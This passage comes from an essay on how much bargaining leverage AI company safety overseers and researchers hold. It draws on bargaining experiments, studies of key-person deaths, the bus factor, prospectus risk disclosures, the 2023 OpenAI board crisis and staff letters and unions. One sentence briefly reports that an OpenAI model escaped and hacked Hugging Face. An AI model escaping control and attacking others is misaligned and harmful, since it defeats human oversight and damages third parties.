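| 4 | 80.0 | 83.2 | 71.8 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 71.5 |
| 6 | 85.7 | 95.4 | 78.8 |

In theory the left-shoe owners could undercut one another until the right-shoe owner got everything, since anyone left out of a 90–10 deal would do better to offer 95–5. The groups of seven without messages came close to this. Across all groups, the strong player averaged 82.5 points without messages and 71.4 with them. In more than half of the 1,845 messages, weak players tried to combine, with one proposing equal shares "for our own good". They almost never reached a deal that included everyone, so an alliance can apparently have an effect without fully succeeding.

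An oversight team is more like the groups with messages, because its members know one another and can talk whenever they like. In those groups, going from three left-shoe owners to six hardly helped the strong player. This suggests that a company gets most of the bargaining benefit from its first few backups. However, the samples were small (five groups for each average), and the effect of messages was statistically significant on its own only in the groups of seven.

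Conversation may also bring in ideas of fairness. In *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (Lu and Stancsics, 2024), groups of three students in Zurich chatted for five minutes about how to divide up to 100 points. In one version, the indispensable player could earn 90 with either of the others or 100 with both. That player's Shapley value is 63, but the average share was about 41, and equal splits were the most common result. In another version, one player contributed nothing and still got about 20 points. *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (De Clippel and Rozen, 2019) found that impartial observers also chose divisions between an equal split and the Shapley value, and an arbitrator in a pay dispute might do the same. A company negotiating over millions of dollars would probably be less generous than students sharing a few francs, but a backup could still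 get more than the theoretical 1/6 or 1/12.

### Promises to stay and access to the work

The company could try to settle everyone's pay years in advance. Hart and Moore's *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (1991, final version 1994) explains why such a deal may not last. An entrepreneur borrows money for a project that earns 10 in each period that she works on it. If she quits, the investor can take the project's assets, but they are worth nothing without her, and nobody can make her work.

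She can credibly promise to keep only 2 of this period's 10, because the investor can seize all 10 at the end of the period if she refuses to pay. She can't credibly promise the same for the next period, because once it begins she can threaten to quit, and the two will renegotiate her share from 2 to 5. Investors foresee this, so some profitable projects never get funded.

The contract in this model covers everything that could happen, and it fails only because she is free to leave. This supports the weaker form of the third premise, that an employer can't enforce the duties in time. For a team that has signed up for four releases, the model predicts a new round of bargaining before each one. The company can hold the members to the current release by paying them when they finish it, but their promise now to accept low pay for the fourth release isn't worth much.

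The company has more control over how many people can do the work. Rajan and Zingales (1998), in *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, argue that access to a critical resource can be a better way of giving someone power than ownership. Access gives a stronger reason to learn to use the resource well, because someone who merely has access gains power by specialising in it, while an owner has power either way.

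The critical resources in oversight include unreleased models, their logs and the company's internal test systems. Whoever gets access to these this year will be hard to replace next year. A company that limits access to one tester to preserve secrecy moves toward the situation in the first row of the Shapley table. Admitting three testers would move it toward the third row instead, though wider access has its own security risks.

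A list of people with access can still overstate the number of backups. *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (Rajan and Zingales, 2001) gives the example of Maurice Saatchi, chairman of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. When investors tried to cut his pay, he left and took many key executives and some important clients with him. The investors owned the company, but these people were used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him. Rajan and Zingales think the directors should have taken an interest much earlier in who reported to whom and who saw which clients. Similarly, a deputy who has only worked through the safety lead, and would follow her to another company, is not really a backup. The theory predicts that deputies who report their own findings to executives will be more useful as replacements.

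Standardising work also makes people easier to replace. Rajan (2012) argued that entrepreneurs who want outside money have to standardise their companies so that everyone, including the entrepreneur, becomes replaceable. An AI company that raises outside money has the same incentive to turn its testers' habits into written procedures. Written procedures should work better for routine tests than for open-ended searches for unknown dangers.

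### Threats, conscience and the value of safety

A deputy strengthens the company's bargaining position only if the company would actually use the deputy. Under the Shapley value, even a poor deputy raises the company's share somewhat. *Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers* (Abreu and Manea, 2024) reaches a different result for a seller who bargains with several buyers in turn but can trade with only some of them. An employer with one post and two candidates has the same problem. If both candidates would produce a value of 1, the paper's formula gives the employer all of it, because the employer can always turn to the other candidate. If the second candidate would produce only 0.4, the employer gets 1/2, the same as with no second candidate, whereas the Shapley value would give it about 0.57. In this model, a deputy who would produce less than half as much value as the safety lead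 gives the company no extra leverage.

Overseers, too, may be bluffing when they threaten to quit a well-paid job for a worse one. A threat to refuse to sign is easier to believe, since the overseer would keep drawing a salary while the release waits. Overseers also have less reason to worry about their reputations when several of them hold vetoes, because outsiders may never learn which of them caused the delay.

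Some overseers would never use their position for money, and how much this helps the company again depends on the rule. Suppose one of two overseers always does the job for ordinary pay. If either can do it, that one honest overseer is enough to prevent hold-up, because the other has no leverage and the company keeps the whole gain of 1. If both must consent, one overseer who holds out for more is enough to cause hold-up, and that overseer and the company split the gain equally. The honest overseer gives up 1/3, but half of that goes to the colleague, whose share rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

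The calculations fit least well when an overseer wants a flaw repaired. A repair can't be divided into thirds. If one overseer insists on it, the others get the same safer model without arguing for it, so each may be tempted to let someone else object. The parties may also disagree about how dangerous the flaw is, and therefore about the total value, which the calculations set at 1.

The value of 1 also leaves out the harm to the public. Suppose a model is unsafe but would still earn the company 1. The Shapley values describe how the company and its overseers would share the proceeds of approving it. With two vetoes, the company would give up 2/3 for the signatures and keep 1/3, so a second veto makes a corrupt approval more expensive but doesn't rule it out. An overseer who can't be bought prevents it if the company needs that person's consent. If any one of three signatures is enough, the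 company can ask someone else. Backups are a good defence against hold-up in testing, but in release approvals they also make it easier for a company to get around a justified refusal.

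## What organisations lose when a key person leaves

The first premise of the hold-up argument is that only a few people can do some of the oversight work in time. Whether that is true depends on how hard these people are to replace. Economists have measured this in other settings, including small German firms and American laboratories.

Economists study sudden deaths and illnesses because these usually have little to do with how the employer is doing. Other departures often happen when a company is already in trouble, so comparing companies that lost someone with companies that didn't would be misleading. Economists pair each person who died with a similar person who lived, and compare how pay, patents or profits changed in the two groups afterwards. The comparison cancels out anything that would have happened to both groups anyway.

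A death is harder for an organisation to absorb than a resignation, because it comes without notice and the person can't answer a successor's questions. But someone who resigns can join a rival or take colleagues along, as Maurice Saatchi did.

### Ordinary workers

Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, used German social security records to study about 34,000 small firms, averaging 14 employees, in which a full-time worker under 65 died between 1980 and 2007. They excluded workers who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the five years before they died, so the deaths were probably unexpected.

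At the first yearly count after the death, these firms had 0.34 fewer workers than the comparison firms. At the second count they had 0.12 fewer, and after that the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. So the typical firm filled the position, but it could take two years. An AI company that released a major model every 110 days would release six in that time.

The remaining colleagues earned about 0.6% more in the year after the death. Over five years, their raises totalled €4,241 per firm, or 13% of the dead worker's annual pay. Jäger and colleagues used a model to infer from these raises that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of the worker's annual pay. The lower figure assumes that part of the raise pays for longer hours. Both figures depend on the model, so the raises themselves are firmer evidence. Surveys of hiring and training costs usually put the cost of replacement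 at about one month's pay, but they omit the expense of keeping the remaining staff and the value of the lost experience.

The raises went mainly to people in the same occupation as the worker who died. When a manager died, colleagues in other occupations seem to have earned less, although this estimate is imprecise. Bargaining theory predicts both results, since an employee gains leverage when a possible substitute is gone and loses it when the missing colleague is essential to the task.

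The average worker who died had trained as an apprentice and earned about €32,000, so the results provide little direct evidence about scarce specialists. Jäger and colleagues found larger raises where few people nearby had the same occupation (€187 a year, against €122 where many did). This fits the premise, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Inventors and scientists

Research staff are a closer comparison. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) linked US patents to tax records, identified 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger, and followed 14,150 people who had patented with them. Eight years after the death, these co-inventors' earnings were 4% lower than they would otherwise have been, and their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15% lower.

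Coworkers who had never patented with the dead inventor showed no comparable loss, so disruption of the firm can't explain the co-inventors' losses. Those losses were greatest among people who had worked together closely, and they consisted mostly of joint inventions that never happened. Jaravel and colleagues found that the evidence fitted better with people learning to work together over several projects than with some pairs suiting each other from the start. If the same is true of testers, a company can't hire a full replacement, however talented, because part of what it lost takes years of joint work to build.

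Academic science shows a similar pattern. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied 112 eminent academics who died suddenly. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

These declines are modest, but they cover only the survivors' work. An employer also loses all of the dead person's work. If one tester left a team of four, the team could lose a quarter of its work plus a few per cent of the other three's work.

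*Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing whether such a loss gives the remaining staff bargaining power. It studies the co-inventors of 845 inventors in Germany who died unexpectedly. Overall, the co-inventors filed about 2% fewer patents a year over the next five years, though the decline was not statistically significant until the third year. Co-inventors who worked for a different employer filed about 5% fewer. Those in the same establishment as the dead inventor had no measurable decline, and they were more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave.

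Poege and colleagues think the employer urgently needed someone to fill the gap and gave the remaining inventors more resources and better conditions, which made up for the loss of their colleague. This is consistent with the Shapley values when one of several interchangeable people leaves. But a death also opens a post, which someone can move into without bargaining. Promotions were more likely when the dead inventor had been senior, and people who have just been promoted have less reason to leave. The results therefore show that employers treat the survivors better, but it is less certain that leverage is the reason.

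Either way, the promotions came soon after the death, well before any fall in patents. A company that loses one of three testers may likewise have to improve terms for the other two before it can tell how the loss has affected their work.

### Leaders, and what grows in their absence

Losing someone for a few weeks can also do damage. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched hospital records to the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. A chief executive's ten-day hospital stay lowered operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average level. The absence from work is longer than the hospital stay. Employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those with no hospital stay.

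Poor company performance might have made the chief executives ill, so Bennedsen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only illnesses that medical research doesn't link to stress, and the result held. Illnesses of other senior managers had about half the effect. Chief executives' illnesses had a larger effect in fast-growing firms and in industries with highly educated staff, and both conditions apply to AI companies.

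Directors seem easier to do without than chief executives. In an earlier paper, also called *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2010) found that firms' performance fell after the deaths of chief executives but not after the deaths of board members. This fits with a board's ability to reassign authority in an afternoon. However, profit is a poor measure of a risk committee's work, because the committee's job is sometimes to give up profit.

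Some organisations do better without their leader. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2024) examined how share prices moved when chief executives died, and concluded that many chief executives reduce shareholder value. The deaths of old chief executives tended to increase it. The price movements also predicted later operating performance, so shareholders apparently knew which executives were helping. The same test would fail for an overseer, because if a safety chief who had delayed several risky releases died, the shares might well rise, and shareholders would be right to expect higher profits the next year.

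Losing a dominant expert can also have benefits. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They used an algorithm to group articles into narrow subfields by wording and keywords, then compared each dead scientist's subfields with similar ones whose star was still alive. The dead scientists' collaborators published less in those subfields, but everyone else published more, by 8% on average according to the working-paper abstract quoted in Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015).

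The new articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and most came from people who had worked in other fields rather than from the stars' established competitors. These outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the stars, who don't appear to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. Fewer newcomers arrived where the stars' close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

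Someone who designed a company's safety tests may unintentionally discourage criticism in the same way, and a successor may notice flaws that colleagues were too deferential to mention. But the biologists who moved in could read everything the star had published, while an outsider can't examine an unreleased model unless the company allows it. The life scientists also had years to fill the gap, and nobody was harmed if a subfield produced little work for a while.

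### The bus factor

Software engineers measure a project's dependence on key people by its bus factor, or truck factor. This is the smallest number of people whose loss would stop the project. The name comes from imagining that a bus hits them.

In 2016 Guilherme Avelino and colleagues published a way to estimate it from a project's record of code changes, in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*. Each programmer gets a score for each file:

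3.293 + 1.098 (for creating the file) + 0.164 × own changes − 0.321 × ln(1 + other people's changes)

The weights come from earlier research on how well programmers knew the code they had worked on. A programmer counts as an author of a file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score anyone has for it. Suppose Ana created a file and has changed it 10 times since, while Ben has changed it 20 times. Ana scores about 5.1 and Ben about 5.8, so both are authors.

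The next step is to remove the programmer who is an author of the most files, then the remaining programmer who is an author of the most, and so on until more than half of the files have no author. The bus factor is the number of people removed. For example, suppose a project has ten files. Ana is the only author of four, Ben of two and Chen of two, and Ana and Ben share the last two. Removing Ana leaves four files with no author, which is fewer than half. Removing Ben as well leaves eight files with no author, so the bus factor is 2.

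Avelino and colleagues applied this method to 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found a bus factor of 1 or 2 in 65% of them. They then asked developers from 67 of the projects whether the results looked right. Identifying who wrote most of the code was evidently easier than judging whether a project could survive without them. In 84% of the valid answers, developers agreed at least partly that the method had found the main authors, but only 53% gave a positive or partly positive answer about the bus factor itself.

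A later study, *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019), by Avelino and another group of colleagues, looked at what happened when such people actually left. Out of 1,932 popular projects, 315 had lost all of their main developers at some point. New ones took over in 128 of these, or 41%. Many of the newcomers stepped in because they used the software themselves. Their main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty in getting permission to change the official code, so some people who were able and willing to do the work had trouble getting access. (Projects also have reason to be careful about whom they let in, since an attacker can pose as a helpful volunteer.)

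The 59% of projects that found no new main developers is not a forecast for AI companies. Volunteers often leave because a project has become less useful, whereas a sudden death is no evidence of whether the work was still needed. A company can also pay someone to take over. The problem with access does apply to AI companies, because a deputy who has to wait for a security clearance can't help with a report due in two days.

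A company could calculate a bus factor for its safety-test code, but the result might be badly misleading. A tester who is good at interpreting strange results may have written very little of the code, and the formula counts a trivial file the same as a vital one. A more useful method would be to list the urgent tasks and ask who has done each one without help in the past year. Even a department of 60 people can depend on a single person for one of those tasks.

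### Skill, local knowledge and the standing to say no

When a safety lead leaves, the company loses several things that it can't all replace in the same way. It can partly replace her skill, such as knowing how to design a test for deception, by hiring other people who have it, if it pays enough and can wait.

A departing overseer knows things about the organisation that no outside hire would, such as which logs are unreliable and which engineer to call at night. A successor can learn them only inside the company, partly from notes but mostly from colleagues who were there. The work on inventors suggests that this takes a long time.

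Her standing is her ability to tell the chief executive that a model isn't ready and have the executive listen. Some of it comes with the post, but the rest comes from having been right before, a reputation outside the company, and colleagues who would object if she were overruled. None of the studies of deaths measures this. The closest evidence comes from Azoulay and colleagues, who found that outsiders kept away from a star's subfield even though the star wasn't blocking them. If reputation alone can deter other scientists, it can plausibly deter a product manager. That influence would disappear when she leaves, even if someone else takes over her post.

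The company also has less reason to replace her standing than her skill. It needs someone who can run the tests, because the report to the regulator depends on them, but it doesn't need someone who will refuse to sign. A new safety lead could run every test and file every report on time, yet give way on points her predecessor would have fought over, and the organisation chart would look the same.

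The measured losses are also hard to apply to oversight. Patents, articles and profits appear every year, so a decline soon becomes visible. Much of an overseer's work is preventing accidents, and a decline in that is harder to see. As an invented example, suppose that one release in 20 has a flaw that would cause a serious accident, and that an experienced safety lead catches 90% of such flaws but her successor catches only half. The chance of an accident rises from 0.5% to 2.5% per release. Over six releases, it rises almost fivefold, from about 3% to 14%. There is still an 86% chance that no accident happens and the handover appears to have gone well.

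A 5% or 15% fall in output could therefore overstate or understate the harm from losing one person. The company may hardly notice if the missing work was routine, but the average is irrelevant if the work included a crucial test that nobody else knew how to interpret. The studies are more helpful for judging how long the effects last. Firms took up to two years to fill an ordinary job, and the effects on close collaborators lasted even longer. This supports the premise for work due within days or weeks, provided that nobody already on the staff can do it. However, most of the firms, teams and scientific fields carried on, so the studies do not support the idea that oversight as a whole would stop if one person left.

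### What companies tell investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe their main business risks in a prospectus, and most list dependence on key staff among them. The warning is so familiar that *How do you price the end of the world?*, Semafor's parody of an AI company's prospectus, includes an entry for "key man risk".

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that risks take up about 94 of the document's roughly 300 pages, and that one of those risks is the reputation of Dario Amodei, the chief executive. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a section headed "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People". The dependence is visible even on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which gives a company organised by the seven co-founders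 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. According to Mowshowitz, control would pass to a trust if enough of the founders left.

The presence of such warnings reveals little, because a company may be sued if it omits a risk that later comes true, while mentioning the risk has almost no downside. Mowshowitz describes these filings as "mostly repetitious boilerplate", though he thinks some parts deserve attention. A general statement that a business depends on its staff doesn't show an investor whether two people or 200 can run a dangerous-capability test.

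As Nolan reports, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models do a growing share of its research, "including our safety research", and that it could lose visibility into its own operations as a result. This could make some overseers easier to replace, because a model can keep running the tests after an overseer leaves. It could also concentrate the risk in the few people who can still tell when the model has run a test badly. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the remaining staff keep doing some of the work by hand.

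A prospectus is also written for people who might lose money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else. If a safety lead's departure only raises the risk of an accident that harms people who own no shares, it may not count as a business risk.

The share sale may have made some staff harder to keep. Many of Anthropic's employees were about to become millionaires, if not billionaires, when trading began on 19 November, and Palazzolo asked the obvious question in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* A tester who no longer needs a salary can quit without another job lined up, so their outside option is better than any rival's offer would suggest.

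### Key-person insurance

A company can insure the life of a key employee, often with cover for serious disability, and receive a payout if the employee dies or can no longer work. It can use the money to pay for recruitment and temporary staff, make up lost profits or repay debts that lenders call in. These policies normally don't cover resignation, because the employer and the employee could arrange one between them. Yet an overseer in her thirties is far more likely to resign than to die, and the insurance doesn't reduce the bargaining power she gets from being able to quit.

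Even when the policy pays, it replaces lost income but doesn't get the work done. In the earlier example, a trained deputy saved the company $23 million if the safety lead fell ill at the wrong moment. A policy that paid $23 million would leave the company just as well off financially without a deputy, but the tests would still be late or done by someone less able. Insurance might even weaken oversight, because a well-insured company has less financial reason to train a deputy.

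The insurance payout also goes to the company, not to the public, whose losses could be far larger. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer could do more good by refusing to sell the policy until the company had a deputy who had already done the key person's job alone.

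## How much leverage AI company staff have

The studies of sudden deaths measure what an employer loses when an employee dies, but they can't show whether employees would use the threat of such a loss to make demands. The hold-up argument assumes that they would, and that someone able to meet those demands would lose a great deal if the staff stopped work. Threats to resign are better evidence on both premises. The largest such threat in the AI industry was made against a board of directors whose job was to oversee the company, and it succeeded in less than two days.

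### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying without giving examples that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors ran a nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business, and their duty was to its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, so investors had no vote on the decision. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day.

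Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the directors to take Altman back, but the directors hired a new interim chief executive instead. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to join the two men at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated them and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had dismissed Altman.

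By late Tuesday Altman had an agreement to return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him, including Sutskever, left the board, and two new directors joined. In March 2024 OpenAI summarised a review by a law firm, whose lawyers found that the directors had acted within their powers and had dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because they were worried about unsafe products. Altman rejoined the board that month.

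OpenAI's board could dismiss a chief executive and find another in days, but it couldn't replace 700 people. As Klein argued, a whole team can't normally make a credible threat to leave at once, but Microsoft's offer made this threat credible. According to the staff letter, Microsoft had assured employees it had jobs for everyone, so people who had learned to work together could keep doing so. Locking them out of OpenAI's models would have had less effect than usual, because Microsoft already had a licence to the technology.

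The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the shares would be worth far less if most of the staff left. Employees therefore had less to gain by staying as more of their colleagues signed.

It is less clear what the directors stood to lose. The staff wrote that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. A director who didn't mind losing the company would have had no reason to give in just to save it. But a mass resignation would have moved much of the work to Microsoft instead of stopping it. The nonprofit's directors had no authority there, so even a board that cared only about safety might have preferred to concede.

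In this episode, the whole workforce used its leverage against the overseers. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cites the episode as one sign that AI researchers hold unusual power. They do seem to have had it that week, but their chief executive and their company's largest investor were on the same side. Nobody had to resign in the end, so it's unknown how many would have.

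### Military contracts and "We Will Not Be Divided"

Staff had much less success in 2026, when they wanted something their managers didn't. Early that year the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its restrictions on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and employees of its rivals published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". More than 200 people at Google and OpenAI had signed by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* puts the later total at nearly 1,000 from Google and over 100 from OpenAI.

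Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that the signatories urged both companies' leaders to "stand together" and keep refusing those two uses. In the passage The Decoder quotes, the signatories say they hope the leaders will do this but threaten no penalty if the leaders don't. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their view that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

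The Shapley values support this reasoning. The Pentagon is like an employer with several backups. If any one of four companies could supply it, the Pentagon would get 4/5 of the value of the deal and would lose little if a single company refused. If all four refused together, they would act as one indispensable party, and the Pentagon's share would fall to half. But the employees could only ask for this alliance, because their executives would have had to form it.

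According to The Decoder, Altman told staff that OpenAI was working on its own Pentagon contract with the limits Anthropic wanted. This may have been a response to the staff, to the publicity around Anthropic, or to neither. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google agreed in late April to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees had signed a letter against such work. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon made similar agreements with the Pentagon.

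Google's staff had more success in 2018, when thousands signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting have since weakened their position. Even in 2018, staff had leverage over Google but not the Pentagon, which, Lovely notes, gave the work to Palantir.

In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes spending months trying to stop Google's deal from the inside. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and appealed to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had far more leverage than he did and had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support killer robots. Dean signed a court brief backing Anthropic, but Turner doubts that Dean used his "immense leverage" against Google's own deal, and Dean stayed after the company signed it.

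This is only Turner's account, and Dean may have argued in private. Still, it is evidence against the assumption that people with leverage will use it. Turner thought Dean's departure would be a disaster for Google, but accepted that a chief scientist can't constantly get his way by threatening to quit. He may be able to make that threat only once in his career, which gives him good reason to save it.

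### "Pacing the Frontier"

In their next large letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026), staff asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The page listed 1,171 signatories at one point, and Willison later gave the number as 1,324.

Many of the signatories were managers, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and the heads of several safety teams. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore poor evidence of staff power over employers, though it shows that people who build models and people who test them can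 agree on a request.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter by the first evening. The percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. They can't be compared directly with the 90% who signed at OpenAI in 2023, because signing this letter involved no commitment. But OpenAI had grown from about 770 employees to more than 10,000 by the same estimate, which would make another near-unanimous threat much harder to organise. In a copy of the list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, so signing seemed risky to some people even though their employers supported the request.

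Mowshowitz called the letter the most important in years but thought it played down the danger. He quoted a harsher critic, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who objected that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems while signatories meant human extinction. Vague wording helps collect signatures, but it also makes it easier for a government to say it has already done what the signatories asked.

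In September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged companies to work together on pacing, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The federal government was less receptive. "We can't pause," said Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), because China wouldn't. (Strictly speaking, he was rejecting something the signatories hadn't yet asked for.)

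It's hard to credit the letter with the debate that followed, because people had learned a week earlier that an OpenAI model had escaped and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The administration was also intervening in releases already. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls and that officials had made OpenAI delay a full release. No group of employees has stopped a release for that long.

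### A union at Google DeepMind

In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at Google DeepMind in London voted by 98% to seek recognition for their union and another, Unite. The company pointed out that its staff as a whole had not voted. According to Nolan, the members wanted Google to restore its promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. They also asked for an independent ethics body and for individuals to have the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

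They were considering "research strikes" if Google refused. As Lovely describes these, staff would withhold work expected to improve Gemini significantly, but continue with minor updates to avoid detection. The tactic exploits an incomplete contract, since Google can't prove that a researcher is withholding a good idea. But executives who don't notice a strike have no reason to concede anything.

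Talks about voluntary recognition failed, and on 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that handles such disputes, to trigger a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). Union officials said management had ignored the staff, while the company said it had acted in good faith. Earlier that month, after a new law gave unions access to workplaces, Google had agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026). By 1 December organisers expected a vote covering about 1,200 people (Steinhorn, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026).

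Winning the ballot may not give staff a say over military work. Steinhorn reports that the company's lawyers want to limit negotiations to matters such as holiday pay and hours. UK law gives them some support, since compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to more. American law also lets companies refuse to bargain over business strategy. It does not protect supervisors' right to unionise, and it lets employers permanently replace people who strike over pay.

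Staff could get around these limits by signing a public agreement to resign if their company crossed specified red lines. A third party could count the signatures without revealing the names. Such an agreement would deal with the fear of being the only one to leave, much as Microsoft's offer did, but it would be hard to write. The red lines would have to be serious enough for others to believe that staff would give up valuable shares over them, but not so extreme that the resignations might come too late to matter. Executives could also try to do nearly the same thing without technically crossing a line.

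An individual right to refuse would be easier to put in a contract but would have less effect. It would protect the person who objects, but the project would continue as long as someone else was willing to do the work.

Staff who resign alone can sometimes win a concession through publicity. A Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts in June (Collins 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*), as did Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, in October (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Neither resignation ended the contracts. But Liguori also published her employment terms, which barred her for life from disparaging DeepMind, and Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to change that clause for everyone.

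### Scarce builders and less scarce testers

The main argument that researchers are powerful is that they are scarce. The Brookings essay repeats one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, but adds that the number has grown. Early in 2025 its author put the pay of standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. That summer Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and in May 2026 Lovely wrote of "billion-dollar compensation packages".

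These offers are evidence of excellent outside options rather than of hold-up, but they make it easier to resign on principle. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI, has since worked at Anthropic and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Someone who can move that easily loses little by objecting to a policy.

Safety staff can often find other jobs too, but their employer may lose less when they go. Jan Leike and Sutskever together led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI. Both left in the same week of May 2024, and Leike publicly criticised the company's priorities. He joined Anthropic within the month. His resignation did not force OpenAI to change course, and the company disbanded the team and continued to release models.

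The difference is smaller where a release has to wait for the tester's work, as with the risk report under the EU's Code. Testers may also have indirect leverage through the colleagues who build models. Suppose a respected tester's resignation costs the company nothing directly but makes each of 20 researchers two percentage points more likely to leave, and each departure would cost $10 million. The expected loss is then $4 million. That is much less than the $22 million the company stood to lose in the safety lead's case, but a company might still pay for repairs to avoid it. This effect depends on the builders caring about safety and the tester being willing to resign publicly.

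So the premise about loss is strongest for the people who train models and weakest for most of the people who test them. A company-wide letter or union makes this difference harder to see, because testers who join share the leverage of those who train models. But they can use it only for demands that both groups support. Many engineers can understand and object to surveillance and autonomous weapons. It would be much harder to organise 1,000 people around a disagreement over how to test for deception.

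### Why a pause could cost a company its researchers

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* explains how the builders' leverage can also work against safety. If a company stopped developing more capable models because tests had found a danger, its capability researchers would have little to do. The essay describes them as having high status and long track records, so they could rally colleagues against the decision, as in November 2023. They could also take their skills and inside knowledge to a rival that hadn't paused. The company would fall behind, and the rival would reach the dangerous level sooner.

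Suppose a six-month pause costs a company $500 million in delayed sales. If it also loses 30 researchers whose departures cost $20 million each, the total rises to $1.1 billion. Executives who expect this may never pause, even if no researcher has threatened to leave. Testers may threaten to leave if the company doesn't pause, but losing builders who oppose a pause would usually cost more.

The essay recommends warning staff early, preparing other projects for them, and offering paid leave, possibly for several years. One reply suggests paying people mainly in cash rather than shares, since shares would lose value during a pause. Another proposes giving every employee a "pause role", a safety project to join if development stops. Such plans could reduce the disruption, though a researcher who mainly wants to build the most capable model might still prefer to work for a rival.

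If every company paused, researchers would have no rival to join. Most of the extra $600 million would disappear, and their bargaining position would weaken. Yet the chief scientists and many other builders who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for the tools that would make a joint pause possible. The essay therefore probably overstates how many would leave, especially if their employer could show them what it had found. No leading company has tested this with a long voluntary pause.

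### Automated research and the people who check it

Lovely argues that researchers should use their leverage soon because they are building their own replacements. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

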